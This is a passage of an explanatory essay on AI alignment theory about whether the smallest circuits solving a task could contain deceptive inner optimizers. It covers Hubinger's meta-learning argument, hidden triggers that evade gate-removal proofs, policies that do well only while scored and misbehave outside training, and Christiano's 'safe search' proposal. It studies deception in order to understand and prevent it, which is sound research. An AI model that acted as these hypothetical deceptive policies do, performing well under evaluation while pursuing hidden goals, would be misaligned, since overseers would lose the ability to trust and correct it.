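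Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the trick. The opponent plays rock throughout training, the player learns to answer with paper, and then the opponent switches to scissors. A circuit can predict rock every time without searching. In the commenter's version, the opponent has to search for new bait in each game, so the smallest circuit that predicts its moves might have to run the same search.

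That search would be a hostile inner optimizer. But the smallest circuit doesn't need to include the opponent's plan to switch, since the plan never affects a move in training. The circuit would keep predicting bait in the later games, and the person who beats the player would still be outside it. An adversary arranged this failure to generalize, which is a real danger for anyone who trains a system on an adversary's behaviour, but the circuit isn't doing well in training to serve its own ends.

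The noisy-agent example tests one possible definition, that a circuit contains an inner optimizer if it shows more optimization than its task requires. Suppose the task is to predict a powerful agent whose choices are subject to random noise. The smallest circuit will predict what the agent would have done without the noise, rather than memorize the noise. If taken as actions, those predictions would serve the agent's goals better than the agent's real behaviour does.

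Someone asked whether "predict well" meant that the predictions had to be indistinguishable from real outputs. If so, a circuit that left out the noise could be detected because it would perform too well. To avoid this problem, Christiano suggested requiring the circuit only to guess the output with high enough probability, and using noise that replaces 5% of outputs with random ones. If the agent has 20 possible moves, a random replacement matches the intended move one time in 20, so a circuit that always predicts the intended move is right 95.25% of the time.

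The example works if the standard is close to that ceiling. If the standard is only 80%, a much cruder circuit might pass by getting the easy moves right and the hard ones wrong. Such a circuit could be far worse than the noisy agent at achieving the agent's goals.

Researchers have since found this denoising effect in trained models. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on one expert who makes mistakes uniformly at random can outperform the expert, but only if it samples at low temperature, which makes it strongly favour its most likely output. The researchers also trained models on chess games between players below a certain rating. According to a Kempner Institute article about the work, also titled *Transcendence*, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 surpassed those ratings, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not. In chess the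 effect works like a majority vote among many weak players, and it depends on variety in the data.

These models weren't minimal circuits, and their improvement came from how they chose moves, not from pressure to be small. They still show what is wrong with the definition. The four-gate majority circuit can also outperform every adviser it learned from, though it plainly has no goal. If three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

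### The predictor with time to spare

The most intricate example builds on Christiano's own example, the smallest circuit that predicts what he will say. Suppose each question comes with a number n, up to some maximum k, and the circuit must predict his answer after n steps of thought. An obvious design chains k copies of a circuit that simulates one step, then selects the answer from the nth copy. For k = 1,024, a standard selector takes about 3,000 gates per bit of the answer.

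A circuit that always runs all k steps and reads the last answer saves those gates. It will be accurate if the simulated Christiano doesn't change the answer after the nth step. The commenter who proposed this imagined that Christiano has decided not to change it for any question that might come from training. On other questions, the simulated Christiano can use the extra steps to scheme.

Another reader asked why a circuit that simulates only one step wouldn't be even smaller. If the answer never changes after the first step, one step is enough and the example fails. But the example could also mean that the simulated Christiano knows n, thinks for n steps and only then holds the answer fixed. In that case, a one-step simulator would get hard questions wrong, and the circuit would need the full chain whenever n is large.

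On that reading, the weak point is the part of the simulated Christiano that recognizes training questions, because the constant-gate proof shows that a minimal circuit can't contain a gate that holds this part's verdict. The commenter anticipated this and replied that in a neural network the recognition might be spread over many parts whose contributions look like noise. In that case the proof doesn't guarantee that a smaller circuit exists. The smallest predictor also might not simulate Christiano step by step. The example is possible, but nobody has shown that its circuit is minimal.

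### What would a "generic" task be?

In reply to the noisy-agent example, Christiano said that the claim would need to assume a "generic" problem or use "daemon" more carefully. The assumption would rule out problems "with the consequentialism embedded in them", which already involve an agent choosing actions for their consequences. The Turing machine example came in a later comment that agreed with this. *Open question* had listed "generic problem" among the ideas that needed a better definition, and Christiano expected definitions to emerge from work on the problem, not to precede it.

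It doesn't help here to read "generic" as "typical", as mathematicians often do, because nobody wants a circuit for a typical function. There are far more functions of n bits than small circuits, so a typical function has no pattern that a small circuit could exploit, and its smallest circuit is not much better than a lookup table. The claim might well be true of such functions.

A more natural reading is that no agent is involved in producing the right answers. This excludes the Turing machine that simulates a person, the game opponent, the noisy agent and the simulated Christiano. It also doesn't assume the conclusion, because a circuit for a larger version of the worm task might still plan, even though that task has no agent in it apart from the bird.

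But this reading also excludes predicting Christiano, which was his original example, and predicting human writing, which is how language models begin their training. It also requires a way to tell whether a process involves an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. If that is right, two people could disagree about whether a task is generic without either being mistaken, and a theorem can't use that condition unless it adopts one formal definition of an agent.

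Another approach is to ask whether the task can be done without an inner optimizer, rather than whether it contains agents. This condition alone excludes almost nothing, because a lookup table could do any of the tasks above without running a search, so it also needs a limit on size. Requiring an optimizer-free circuit as small as the smallest circuit of any kind assumes most of the conclusion. If the condition allows a circuit that is 10% larger, the claim has some content, but it then needs a reason why an inner optimizer could never save that last 10%, and the removal arguments don't supply one.

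Christiano's later comments suggest a better option, which is to keep the same tasks and change the claim. By then Hubinger's argument about circuits that learn internally had largely persuaded him that minimal circuits can be deceptive. He asked whether the search for minimal circuits can itself be responsible for the deception, or whether something else is always responsible and the search is "an innocent bystander".

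In the examples where the task contains an agent, the search doesn't seem to be the source of the problem. The hostility came from the game opponent, and the scheming would have to come from the simulated Christiano. In Dai's example, by contrast, nothing in the task has to want food for its own sake. The circuit pursues food instead of fitness because it has too few gates. It has the wrong goal, but it does well in training simply by pursuing food, without deception.

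## Does the need to learn put an optimizer in the smallest circuit?

Unlike Dai's example, Hubinger's 2019 argument is about deception, and it doesn't need a task with an agent in it. It grew out of research Hubinger did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. The key idea is meta-learning, in which the solution to a task itself runs a learning procedure.

Suppose a circuit is given a thousand labelled photos and has to label one more. In one input the labels separate cats from dogs, and in the next they separate healthy leaves from diseased ones. People solve such problems by training a model on the labelled photos and running it on the new one, and Hubinger thought the smallest circuit would plausibly do the same. Because the circuit has no memory between inputs, it would have to do all its learning in a single run and start again for the next input.

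Such a circuit counts as an optimizer under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), because it searches through possible policies for one that scores well. The circuit's goal may be harmless, since fitting the labelled photos is close to what the designers want. The danger comes from the model it finds, which could be another optimizer with its own goal. Hubinger noted that this danger differs from the original worry about inner optimizers, which concerned the objective a system learns.

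### Tasks, policies and returns

Hubinger treats each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step. It has five parts:

- a set of states, X
- a set of actions, A
- a probability p(x) of starting in each state x
- a rule P for the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action
- a reward r for taking an action in a state

A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. Here the policy is the circuit, which takes the state as input and outputs the action. In the photo example, the state is the labelled photos plus the new photo, and the action is a label. The reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, and the task ends after one step. A game would have many steps, and the circuit would run once at each.

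The expected return of π on task T, written V_T(π), is the average total reward π collects when the starting state is drawn from p. V_T(π | x) is the same average when the starting state is x.

The last component is a test, C, for deceptive behaviour. C(π, x) is true if π behaves deceptively in state x, and π counts as deceptive if C(π, x) is true for even one state in the task, however rare. Hubinger doesn't specify how to distinguish deceptive behaviour from other behaviour.

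### The premises and the combined task

The argument has two premises. The first is that, for some set of tasks and some required average return B, the smallest circuit that reaches B is a learner, meaning that it searches for a good policy and then runs it. The second is that the learner finds and runs a deceptive policy on at least one of these tasks, called the bad task.

Christiano asked about the smallest circuit for a single problem, so Hubinger merges a set of N tasks into one. The combined task includes all their states, kept separate so that each state belongs to exactly one of the original tasks. Each run starts with one of the N tasks, chosen with equal probability, and a starting state drawn from that task's own starting distribution. The actions, rewards and changes of state are then those of the chosen task for the whole run.

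The expected return on the combined task, V\*(π), is then

V\*(π) = Σ_T (1/N) Σ_x p_T(x) V_T(π | x) = (1/N) Σ_T V_T(π)

The inner sum, over the states of task T, equals V_T(π) because a run that starts in T stays in T. So the return on the combined task is the average return on the separate tasks, and the same circuits reach B by either measure. The smallest of these circuits is therefore the same too, and it is the learner. The combined task includes the states of the bad task, so the learner is deceptive on the combined task too.

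Suppose there are three tasks and the required average return is 0.7. The smallest circuit that reaches it has 1,000 gates and gets returns of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, which average exactly 0.7. Its policy on the third task is deceptive. In the combined task, each of the three comes up a third of the time, so the circuit's expected return is also 0.7. No smaller circuit can reach 0.7 on the combined task, because it would also average 0.7 over the separate tasks, where 1,000 gates is the minimum.

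The proof has one small gap. Each state of the combined task belongs to a single original task, so the input identifies the task. If the original inputs lacked this information, adding it might allow a smaller circuit. The photo example does not have this problem, because the labelled photos are already part of the input.

### Where the argument gets its force

A commenter soon pointed out that every step of the proof would still hold if C stood for any property of behaviour, such as turning left in some state, so the proof isn't specific to deception. The proof needs only a set of tasks whose smallest circuit misbehaves on one of them, and it doesn't use the premise that the circuit searches for a policy.

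The commenter also observed that the converse holds. If the smallest circuit for some single task is deceptive, then a set containing only that task meets the condition. Hubinger had therefore proved that two open problems are equivalent, without settling either. The construction also works for other measures of size, such as depth or description length. Exactly the same circuits meet both standards, so the smallest circuit by either measure is the same in both cases.

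Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general but was much less confident that its assumptions would hold for other properties. He included the details about search to give a plausible story of how a minimal circuit might come to run a deceptive policy.

Critics of the first premise reply that a circuit could store finished policies instead of learning them, so the argument depends on whether learning policies ever takes fewer gates than storing them. Hubinger also wanted the tasks to be natural, because the conclusion would be trivial if a task rewarded deception, as poker rewards bluffing.

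*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that learning could arise in natural tasks, quoting a 2019 paper by Ortega and colleagues on "spontaneous" meta-learning, which can occur when a predictor has limited capacity and its data come from a single source. A commenter objected that the 2019 paper shows only that training on one source can be equivalent to training on several, and doesn't discuss whether the trained model runs a search. Hubinger accepted this reading of the proof but thought it supported the broader point that a model can acquire a learning algorithm even when nobody has set it a learning problem.

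Hubinger supports the second premise with an argument from simplicity. If simple patterns are common in real data, a learner that works well on such data must favour simple models to some degree. Many short programs are powerful optimizers with very simple goals, few of which are the goals designers want. Some of these optimizers would also have a reason to perform well, because being chosen would serve their goals. The simplest program that does a hard enough task is therefore probably misaligned.

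This argument is close to Christiano's about Solomonoff induction, but it is weaker inside a circuit because the learner has to include enough gates to run every candidate it tests. The second premise therefore requires a deceptive policy that is simple and also takes few enough gates to run, and Hubinger doesn't give an example of one.

### Failure that the average allows

The return of 0.4 on the third task may have nothing to do with deception. A required average lets a circuit do badly on one task if it does well on the others. If the maximum return is 1, a circuit that gets full marks on two of the three tasks needs only 0.1 on the third to average 0.7. With 100 tasks and a required average of 0.99, it can score zero on one of them.

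A search for the smallest circuit will use this slack wherever it saves gates. Perhaps a circuit with returns of 0.9 on all three tasks would need 1,200 gates, and the 1,000-gate circuit saves 200 by having a learner too crude for the third task. Its policy on that task would then be incompetent, and might be just guessing. A policy that pursued a goal of its own could have the same average return.

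The reduction doesn't depend on the slack, however. Suppose the standard requires at least 0.7 on every task separately, so the circuit with returns of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 fails. The standard for the combined task must then require 0.7 on the runs that begin in each original task, instead of 0.7 overall. With that change, the same circuits still qualify in both cases. But a deceptive circuit would now have to do fairly well on the bad task, which makes the second premise harder to satisfy and much more worrying if it holds.

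### Bad states inside and outside training

This argument involves two kinds of training: the learner trains a policy on the examples in its input, and the outer search scores the learner's final answers. A policy could fit all the labelled photos and then deliberately mislabel the new one. The learner would not detect this, but the outer search would score the answer as wrong, and the return on that task would fall. Designers could find the problem by looking at the three returns separately. The usual fear about deception is instead that a system will perform well only while someone is scoring it.

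To match that fear, the policy must answer well throughout the outer training and misbehave only in states that never occur there. Hubinger's definition allows this because C covers every state in the task, including those with no chance of occurring. The returns might then be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and we couldn't tell from them that the third policy is dangerous.

But almost any minimal circuit makes mistakes outside training. The bare wire that replaces the majority of three bits gives the wrong answer on half the inputs that training left out. If C is true of every harmful mistake, a badly placed wire could be "deceptive", and the conclusion would be true but uninteresting. To capture Christiano's worry, C has to be true only of behaviour that competently serves some other goal.

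If C does that, Hubinger's circuit can contain a hidden trigger that the constant-gate proof doesn't rule out. That proof removes gates whose values never change in training, such as a separate check for the end of training. But a policy that the learner has just found exists as data on the wires, and general-purpose gates run it. The gates that evaluate a hidden trigger in one task's policy also help run the policies of other tasks, so their values vary and they can't be replaced with constants.

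Deleting the trigger worked for Jermyn's stored program, but it also fails here, because the circuit doesn't store the trigger. The learner produces it each time it learns the task. To remove it, the outer search would have to find a learner that learns a different policy, and that learner might be larger.

### Why a small learner may find a large model

Hubinger's main point is that the fastest way to search for a model doesn't lead to the fastest model. A programmer in a hurry accepts the first program that works, even if it runs slowly. Similarly, the search that uses the fewest gates doesn't lead to the model with the fewest gates.

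Suppose the learner tests every program of a certain length on the examples in its input, then uses one that fits. Programs A and B both fit. A is 30 bits long and takes 1,000 gates to run on one example, while B is 20 bits long and takes 100,000 gates. There are about a billion 30-bit programs, so a learner that finds A needs about a trillion gates per example. There are about a million 20-bit programs, so a learner that finds B needs about 100 billion. The learner that finds B is roughly ten times smaller, even though B takes a hundred times as many gates to run as A.

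If this were the only task, the smallest circuit wouldn't search, because it could contain A directly and need only 1,000 gates. The outer search could also test fewer candidates if A were near the front of the list. With a great many tasks, each with its own best program, the programs can't all be near the front, and storing them all takes gates too. A real minimal circuit would probably learn by a more efficient method than exhaustive testing. But any learner has to balance the computation spent finding a model against the computation spent running it, and there is no general reason for the smallest model to give the best balance.

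In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger argued that a fast search will favour whatever is easiest to reach, which probably means simple algorithms. Program B has that advantage. It could be an optimizer that has a very simple goal and works out, every time it runs, that it should do the task well for now.

In *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, Yonadav Shavit compared this kind of optimizer, which has a simple goal, with two others. One is honest and aims fairly directly at the task. The other does the same until it detects a sign that training is over. Checking for that sign makes it slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so a preference for short or fast programs would not favour it. The optimizer with the simple goal is shorter than the honest one but slower, because it has to keep rediscovering why it should perform. The second premise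 is therefore most plausible for the optimizer with the simple goal, which is a downstream inner optimizer of the kind Christiano expected a minimal circuit to do without. It could survive inside a learner because the learner doesn't choose policies by their number of gates.

Shavit didn't fully accept Hubinger's proof, and also doubted that training would favour optimizers that build further optimizers, level after level. Shavit asked why, if an inner search could find a much better strategy, the outer search couldn't have found it with a little more effort. An inner search would also have to detect, within a single run, that it should hand over to a deeper one. Shavit knew of no examples of this in nature or human development.

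These are reasons to doubt a long chain of searches, but Hubinger's argument requires only one learner inside the circuit. Evolution, for example, produced brains that learn during their lifetimes. But evolution doesn't minimize gates, so this example shows that a search can produce a learner, not that the learner is the smallest solution.

### Passing the guarantee on

Hubinger blamed the failure on the outer search's standard, which rewards the circuit for being minimal but doesn't reward it for finding minimal circuits. Even if every minimal circuit that doesn't learn were safe, that guarantee wouldn't extend to the policies a minimal learner finds. Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". A solution would be a training method that produces models which use the same method when they train something themselves. Hubinger later added that a preference for simplicity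 may have the same problem, because the simplest search might not measure simplicity the same way as the search that selected it.

Even when nothing learns, the smallest circuit for a set of tasks doesn't always use the smallest solution to each. Suppose one task requires the majority of three bits on all eight inputs, and another requires it only when the first two bits agree. The smallest circuit for the second task alone is a wire with no gates. The smallest circuit for both is the four-gate majority circuit, so it uses four gates on a task that needs none. The extra gates do no harm here, and they give the right answers on inputs that the second task leaves out.

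Marc Carauleanu, who worked on the question under Hubinger's mentorship, suggested that the outer pressure might affect the inner search after all. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts all of a network's parameters, including any that make up a learner inside it. If the training penalizes computation, it can push that learner towards faster models too.

The outer pressure does limit how large the inner model can be, as the two programs above show. If B took 10 million gates to run instead of 100,000, a learner that found it would need about ten trillion gates per example, and the learner that finds A would be smaller. But B is ten bits shorter than A, which cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 1,024, so B can be up to about a thousand times larger than A before the learner that finds A becomes the smaller one. Other tasks may weaken the limit further.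 If they force the learner to cover both kinds of program anyway, it will find both A and B, and the gate count gives little reason to choose A.

Another researcher whom Hubinger mentored spent the summer of 2022 looking for a complexity measure that an inner search would inherit from the outer search, and reported that roughly none of the attempts had worked. One difficulty is that a slight change in the outer measure can change which inner search is best, so the inner measure may jump. Many standard theorems that guarantee a stable point apply only when there are no such jumps.

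The most promising attempt required every circuit to be a tree, in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate, though inputs can feed any number of gates. The idea was that different tasks could then share no gates, so the smallest tree for a set of tasks must contain the smallest tree for each one. This works if every task has its own output but fails if the tasks share one, as they do in Hubinger's construction. For example, the four-gate majority circuit is a tree that solves both of the majority tasks above without containing the smallest solution to the easier one.

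Trees are also very wasteful, because they have to repeat a calculation every time its result is used. Even the usual circuit for adding binary digits sends some outputs to more than one gate. The researcher worried that a rule this strict would push circuits towards lookup tables and might prevent them from generalizing at all.

A learner tests many candidate models but uses only one, so running the chosen model is a tiny part of the total computation, and a penalty on the total does little to make that model fast. Another proposal was to give the learner a tool that tests a candidate on a set of examples and reports its overall score, and to penalize computation inside the tool much less, so that the chosen model's speed would matter more. But a learner might disguise other difficult calculations as candidates to get the lower penalty. And for a task that isn't neatly divided into smaller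 ones, nobody would know which examples to put in the tool.

### Rewarding a model for searching safely

In the comments on *Open question* in June 2021, Christiano called Hubinger's argument "reasonably convincing" and asked whether the search for minimal circuits was only incidental.

In Hubinger's example, the deceptive policy comes mostly from the inner learner. If a programmer wrote the same learner by hand, without trying to save gates, the learner would still find that policy. But minimizing the circuit's size also contributes, because a precaution against deceptive policies takes gates, and the smallest circuit will leave it out if it never improves the return in training.

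Christiano hoped that if searching for computations that use few resources is safe in itself, designers could get a model to use the same kind of search internally. The proposal assumes that some trick, perhaps a heavy penalty on the computation done by one part of a model, finds good models without ever producing deception. Christiano called this "safe" search. It also has to be competitive, meaning that it finds models about as good as those from ordinary search.

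Suppose designers use safe search to find a model, M, and ask it whether a bridge will need replacing within 30 years. M has records of other bridges. It runs an unsafe search for a smaller model, X, that predicts those records well, and then reports X's forecast for the new bridge. X also does well on records M held back for testing, but it is deceptive and will give bad forecasts on some inputs that M's own training never covered. This is Hubinger's counterexample again, with M as the learner and X as the policy it finds.

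Nobody can check a 30-year forecast today, so a human evaluator with AI assistance has to judge it by how M reached it. The best evidence for the forecast is that it came from X, which did well on the records. But M could have used safe search to find another model, X\*, that does equally well on them. If X predicts that the bridge will last and X\* predicts that it won't, an evaluator who understands the case for safe search should trust X\* more. The evaluator then rates M higher for using X\*, so training pushes M towards safe search.

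The proposal changes the standard that the outer search applies. In Hubinger's construction, a precaution that doesn't raise the return wastes gates. Under the proposal, the return is the evaluator's rating, so a precaution that raises the rating can justify its gates even if nobody ever learns how the bridge fared. Christiano saw this as an instance of a general rule that a model doing risky thinking for its designers should take every precaution they would take themselves.

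If M can run an unsafe search and describe it as a safe one without the evaluator noticing, both forecasts will get the same rating and the pressure disappears. Christiano also limited the proposal to low-stakes settings, where the aim is to reward honest answers and no single mistake is a disaster. It does not cover a deceptive X that waits for one decisive opportunity.

Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether a penalty on computation could work at every level in this way. But he found the idea plausible enough that he didn't see Hubinger's counterexample as a reason to give up on such penalties.

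## Is searching or learning ever the smallest way to do a task?

Hubinger's argument works only if there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit is a learner. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found this hard to believe. People use machine learning to recognize images because nobody can write the finished program by hand. If someone could, running that program would take less work than training a model and then running it. Christiano's outer search can find the finished program because it tries every circuit.

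Shah applied Christiano's first intuition to learning. If minimizing a circuit removes the reasoning that ends in "yes, predict well", it should also replace a search with its result. A circuit that handles several tasks could identify the current task and then run a stored policy for it.

### Storing policies or learning them

Hubinger expected the smallest circuit to be a lookup table when there are only a few tasks. The table grows with each added task, but a learner handles one task per run, so it can take on more tasks of the same kind without growing. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored task takes 1,000 gates and a learner takes 1,000,000. The two are the same size at 1,000 tasks, and at 10,000 tasks the table is ten times as large as the learner.

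If the stored policies can share gates, the tie comes at a much larger number of tasks. Shah suggested that something like a table could be built out of higher-level abstractions. If 200,000 shared gates detect features such as fur and leaf veins, and each task adds only 50 more, the tie moves from 1,000 tasks to 16,000.

Even when a learner is smaller than a lookup table, some third design may be smaller still. Hubinger's example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, which is shaped like a bowl. There are far too many such functions to store an answer for each, and Hubinger would have been surprised if any design were smaller than a method like gradient descent, which steps downhill until it reaches the bottom.

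For the simplest bowl-shaped functions, though, a formula takes a smaller circuit than either a table or gradient descent. The lowest point of ax² + bx + c, with a positive, is at x = −b/2a. If a and b are 16-bit numbers, a table needs about four billion rows. Gradient descent needs at least one multiplication per step, so 20 steps take 20 multipliers of a few thousand gates each. The formula needs one divider, which is about the size of one or two multipliers.

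Shah accepted that a lookup table couldn't be the fastest solution for an unlimited set of inputs, but still didn't expect the fastest solution to be a learner. Shah guessed that it would be a combination of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. On this view, people use learning because they don't yet know enough to write those heuristics down.

In an example from Demski, there is no obvious point at which recognizing a pattern becomes learning it. A circuit receives a record of rainy and sunny days and predicts the next day. If rain always lasts exactly two days, the circuit needs only that rule. If the pattern varies from record to record, the circuit has to identify which one applies. It can store a rule for each pattern if there are only a few, but with enough patterns, a general procedure for learning them may be simpler.

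That general procedure might just count how often rain has followed each recent sequence of days. It would learn without testing any candidate models. Hubinger's premise therefore requires a learner that also searches for a policy and might find a dangerous one.

### What a lookup costs

Shah's objection works better for fast programs than for small circuits. Christiano agreed that a table would always be faster than meta-learning on a machine that can read one entry and skip the rest, but pointed out that a circuit needs gates for every entry, even if a given input uses only one.

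When a list doubles in length, a program needs only a few more steps to check whether an item is on it, but a circuit needs about twice as many gates. Mazor and Pass (2023) ran into this obstacle in *The Non-Uniform Perebor Conjecture for Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity is False* when they converted a fast algorithm into a circuit.

They avoided the problem by batching lookups. Their circuit puts the list and all the queries into a single sequence and sorts it, which brings each query together with any matching entry. One pass marks the matches, and a second sort restores the original order. A thousand lookups in a list of a million then need far less circuitry than a thousand separate ones. But batching needs all the queries at once, so if each query depends on the previous answer, every lookup needs its own pass. It also doesn't help Shah's design, which looks up only one policy per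 run.

A circuit can still encode a table with fewer gates than the table has rows. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) explains that Lupanov's construction needs only about 2ⁿ/n gates for any function with n input bits and one output bit. For 40 input bits, that is about 27 billion gates for 1.1 trillion rows. The construction handles several input bits at a time, so many rows share the gates that locate them.

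### The gate cost of search

A program can test 1,000 candidates by running the same evaluator, the part that scores a candidate, in a loop. A circuit has no loops, so it needs about 1,000 copies of the evaluator. At 500 gates per copy, the circuit needs 500,000 gates, plus some more to pick the best candidate.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may favour search because a search procedure is a compressed form of the policy it produces. This compression shortens the policy's description, but the saving doesn't carry over to the number of gates in a circuit.

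The copies needn't be complete, though. If 300 of the evaluator's 500 gates process only the input, the circuit needs only one copy of those 300, and the total falls from 500,000 to 200,300. A search can also test far fewer candidates if each test narrows down the rest. One standard circuit for dividing binary numbers tries a 1 for each digit of the answer, subtracts, and keeps the 1 if the result isn't negative. For a 16-digit answer, this takes 16 tests instead of 65,536. The divider in the formula for bowls may therefore contain a small, harmless search.

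Whether storing answers or searching for them takes fewer gates depends on what varies between inputs. Suppose a map has 1,000 towns with up to four roads out of each. A circuit receives the current town and the destination, and outputs the next road to take. Identifying a town takes ten bits and choosing one of four roads takes two, so the circuit has 20 input bits and two output bits. A table of the answers takes roughly 100,000 gates by Lupanov's estimate. A planner that compares routes might have to process all 4,000 roads in each of 30 rounds. At 100 gates per road per round, it would need 12 million gates.

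So the table is much smaller when only the two towns vary. If the road lengths are also part of the input, a full table becomes impossibly large, and 12 million gates is small by comparison.

### When would a minimal circuit memorize?

Demski at first thought that a minimal circuit would never search, but would do something closer to memorizing what a search finds. The commenter who had proposed the hostile game opponent replied that a circuit can simulate a program, including any search it runs, with only moderate overhead.

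A simple method of turning a Turing machine into a circuit gives a circuit whose size is roughly the square of the machine's running time. *Simple circuit simulations of classical and quantum Turing machines* (2021) arranges the gates like bricks in a wall, with two rows for each step of the machine. Each row covers all the tape the machine might have reached, because the machine's position depends on the input. For 1,000 steps, the wall has about two million gates, each of which handles whole symbols instead of single bits.

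The overhead is much lower if the machine moves along the tape on a fixed schedule, because the circuit then needs gates only for the places the machine visits. According to *Communication Complexity and Secure Function Evaluation*, any Turing machine can run this way, and T steps then take T gates multiplied by some power of the logarithm of T. Programs that can jump to any place in memory need more gates, roughly their running time multiplied by the amount of memory they use in a general conversion. Special gates that can each read from a table remove most of this overhead, which fits Christiano's point that ordinary circuits need gates for the whole table.

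After this exchange, Demski suggested that searching and memorizing need about the same number of gates when the search takes time exponential in the length of the input. A minimal circuit would search if the search is faster than that, and memorize if it is slower.

For a 40-bit input with 20-bit candidates, testing every candidate at 500 gates each takes about 500 million gates, while a table of the answers takes about 550 billion. With 40-bit candidates, testing them all takes about 550 trillion gates and a table takes about 1.1 trillion. The smaller of the two designs changes from search to table roughly where Demski said it would.

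But the smallest circuit might instead use a formula, as it could for the bowls, or store some of the answers and search for the rest.

### Storing some answers and searching for the rest

Designs that mix storage and search work well for inverting a function, which means finding an input that produces a given output. Suppose a function f shuffles a trillion values, so that no two inputs give the same output. Storing every answer takes a trillion entries, and brute force may take a trillion trials.

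Martin Hellman published a way to combine the two in 1980. His method starts from some value, applies f a million times, and stores only the first and last values of this chain. About a million such chains can cover all trillion values. To invert a value, the method applies f to it repeatedly until it reaches the end of a stored chain. It then goes to the start of that chain and applies f until it reaches the input that f maps to the original value. This takes about a million stored pairs and a million applications of f.

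Fiat and Naor later extended the method to functions that aren't shuffles. Converting their version directly into a circuit doesn't beat brute force, because the circuit needs too many lookups. Mazor and Pass batched the lookups and changed the balance between storage and search, and proved that a circuit of about 2^(4n/5) gates can invert any efficiently computable function from n bits to n bits. For 100 bits, that is about a million times fewer gates than 2¹⁰⁰, ignoring smaller factors.

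The same approach is useful for other problems. *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (2025) quotes earlier researchers who found it striking that such a general tool gave the best known tradeoff between storage and time for several different problems.

Mazor and Pass's circuit searches and is far smaller than a table. This is some evidence that searching can save gates, though nobody has shown that the circuit is minimal, and for many particular functions it clearly isn't. The search also has a fixed and harmless objective, to find an input that matches.

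A reader of Marc Carauleanu's discussion of Hubinger's argument expected a similar mixture in board games. Complete tables of chess endgames can take petabytes, while the programs that compute them take kilobytes. If both storage and time count against a design, a good one might store the most common endgames and compute the others when they arise. A system that must play many board games might learn the general method and adapt it to each game.

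Circuits can also save gates by using the same parts for different jobs on different inputs. One of Christiano's readers imagined a task that breaks into instances of two subproblems, A and B. Suppose an input can contain up to ten instances of each, but never more than 12 in total. With separate solvers of 500 gates each, the circuit needs ten of each kind, or 10,000 gates. If a 700-gate block can solve either subproblem, depending on a control signal, 12 blocks are enough, for a total of 8,400 gates. The second design is smaller as long as producing the control signals takes fewer than 1,600 gates.

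The reader expected the smallest circuit for a task with many kinds of subproblem to work somewhat like a computer's processor, with blocks for common operations and other gates controlling what each block does on a particular input. Hubinger's circuit needs something like a processor to run the policies it finds, though a processor isn't itself a learner. The constant-gate proof might not rule out a hidden disposition in either kind of circuit.

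### Search under a fixed budget

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov applied the argument against search to more than circuits. Programmers like search because it makes programs short. An extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Vendrov thought it was probably the shortest sorting program, though it can take practically forever.

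Gradient descent works under different limits. In Vendrov's sketch, it adjusts a computation with at most 50 sequential steps, each with at most 100 million multiplications and additions. Any computation the network uses to test candidates is unavailable for running a better policy. Vendrov therefore expected training to produce something more like a bundle of heuristics.

Vendrov saw this as an argument against Hubinger's premise, but noted that they were asking different questions. Hubinger wanted to know whether a penalty on computation could rule out deception completely, while Vendrov wanted to know what training normally produces. Vendrov allowed for exceptions, such as agents trained in random mazes, where there are few regularities to exploit and search may be the only good option.

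Search is more likely to appear in a minimal circuit than in Vendrov's network. In a network of fixed size, storing more knowledge carries no penalty until the space runs out. In a minimal circuit, storage and search both add gates, so a circuit that searches can be smaller if the search replaces enough storage.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 work, makes a similar case for heuristics when training uses far more computation than running the trained model does. It gives Go, chess and shogi as exceptions, because the best programs for those games used learned heuristics to guide a search at each move. People wrote the search in those programs, but training can also produce a network that plans, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues show in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

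John Wentworth defended the idea of inner search in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He describes general search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. The process can use constraints to rule out most possible plans without generating each one in full. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might start with the tightest constraint, a full calendar. Once they find a free hour, they can pick a store close to wherever they will be.

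Such a process depends on good heuristics, and one way to get them is to solve an easier version of the problem. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a rough guide to which path to try first. This works for any destination. Wentworth also pointed out that a search process can call itself to solve subproblems. Planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for instance, may involve using the same process to plan a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

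These arguments largely changed Vendrov's mind. Vendrov now thought training might well produce something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses distance estimates to choose which path to extend next. But Vendrov thought the second argument applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same part repeatedly. Transformers, the usual design for language models, can't do this within a single pass. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) raised a similar doubt, because a transformer that evaluates candidates at several points in a pass would have to learn the evaluation separately for each point.

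A circuit has the same limitation, so a search that uses itself saves no gates. Better heuristics do save gates by reducing the number of candidates.

But a wide range of goals isn't enough to make general search worthwhile. The table for the road map handles about a million pairs of towns with far fewer gates than the planner. Search becomes more attractive when the surroundings vary too. One of Wentworth's readers argued that the real world favours general search for this reason, since agents often face problems unlike any they have met before and can't have memorized the answers. Christiano's outer search would be pushed towards general search in this way only if the training inputs were so varied that storing the answers took a lot of gates.

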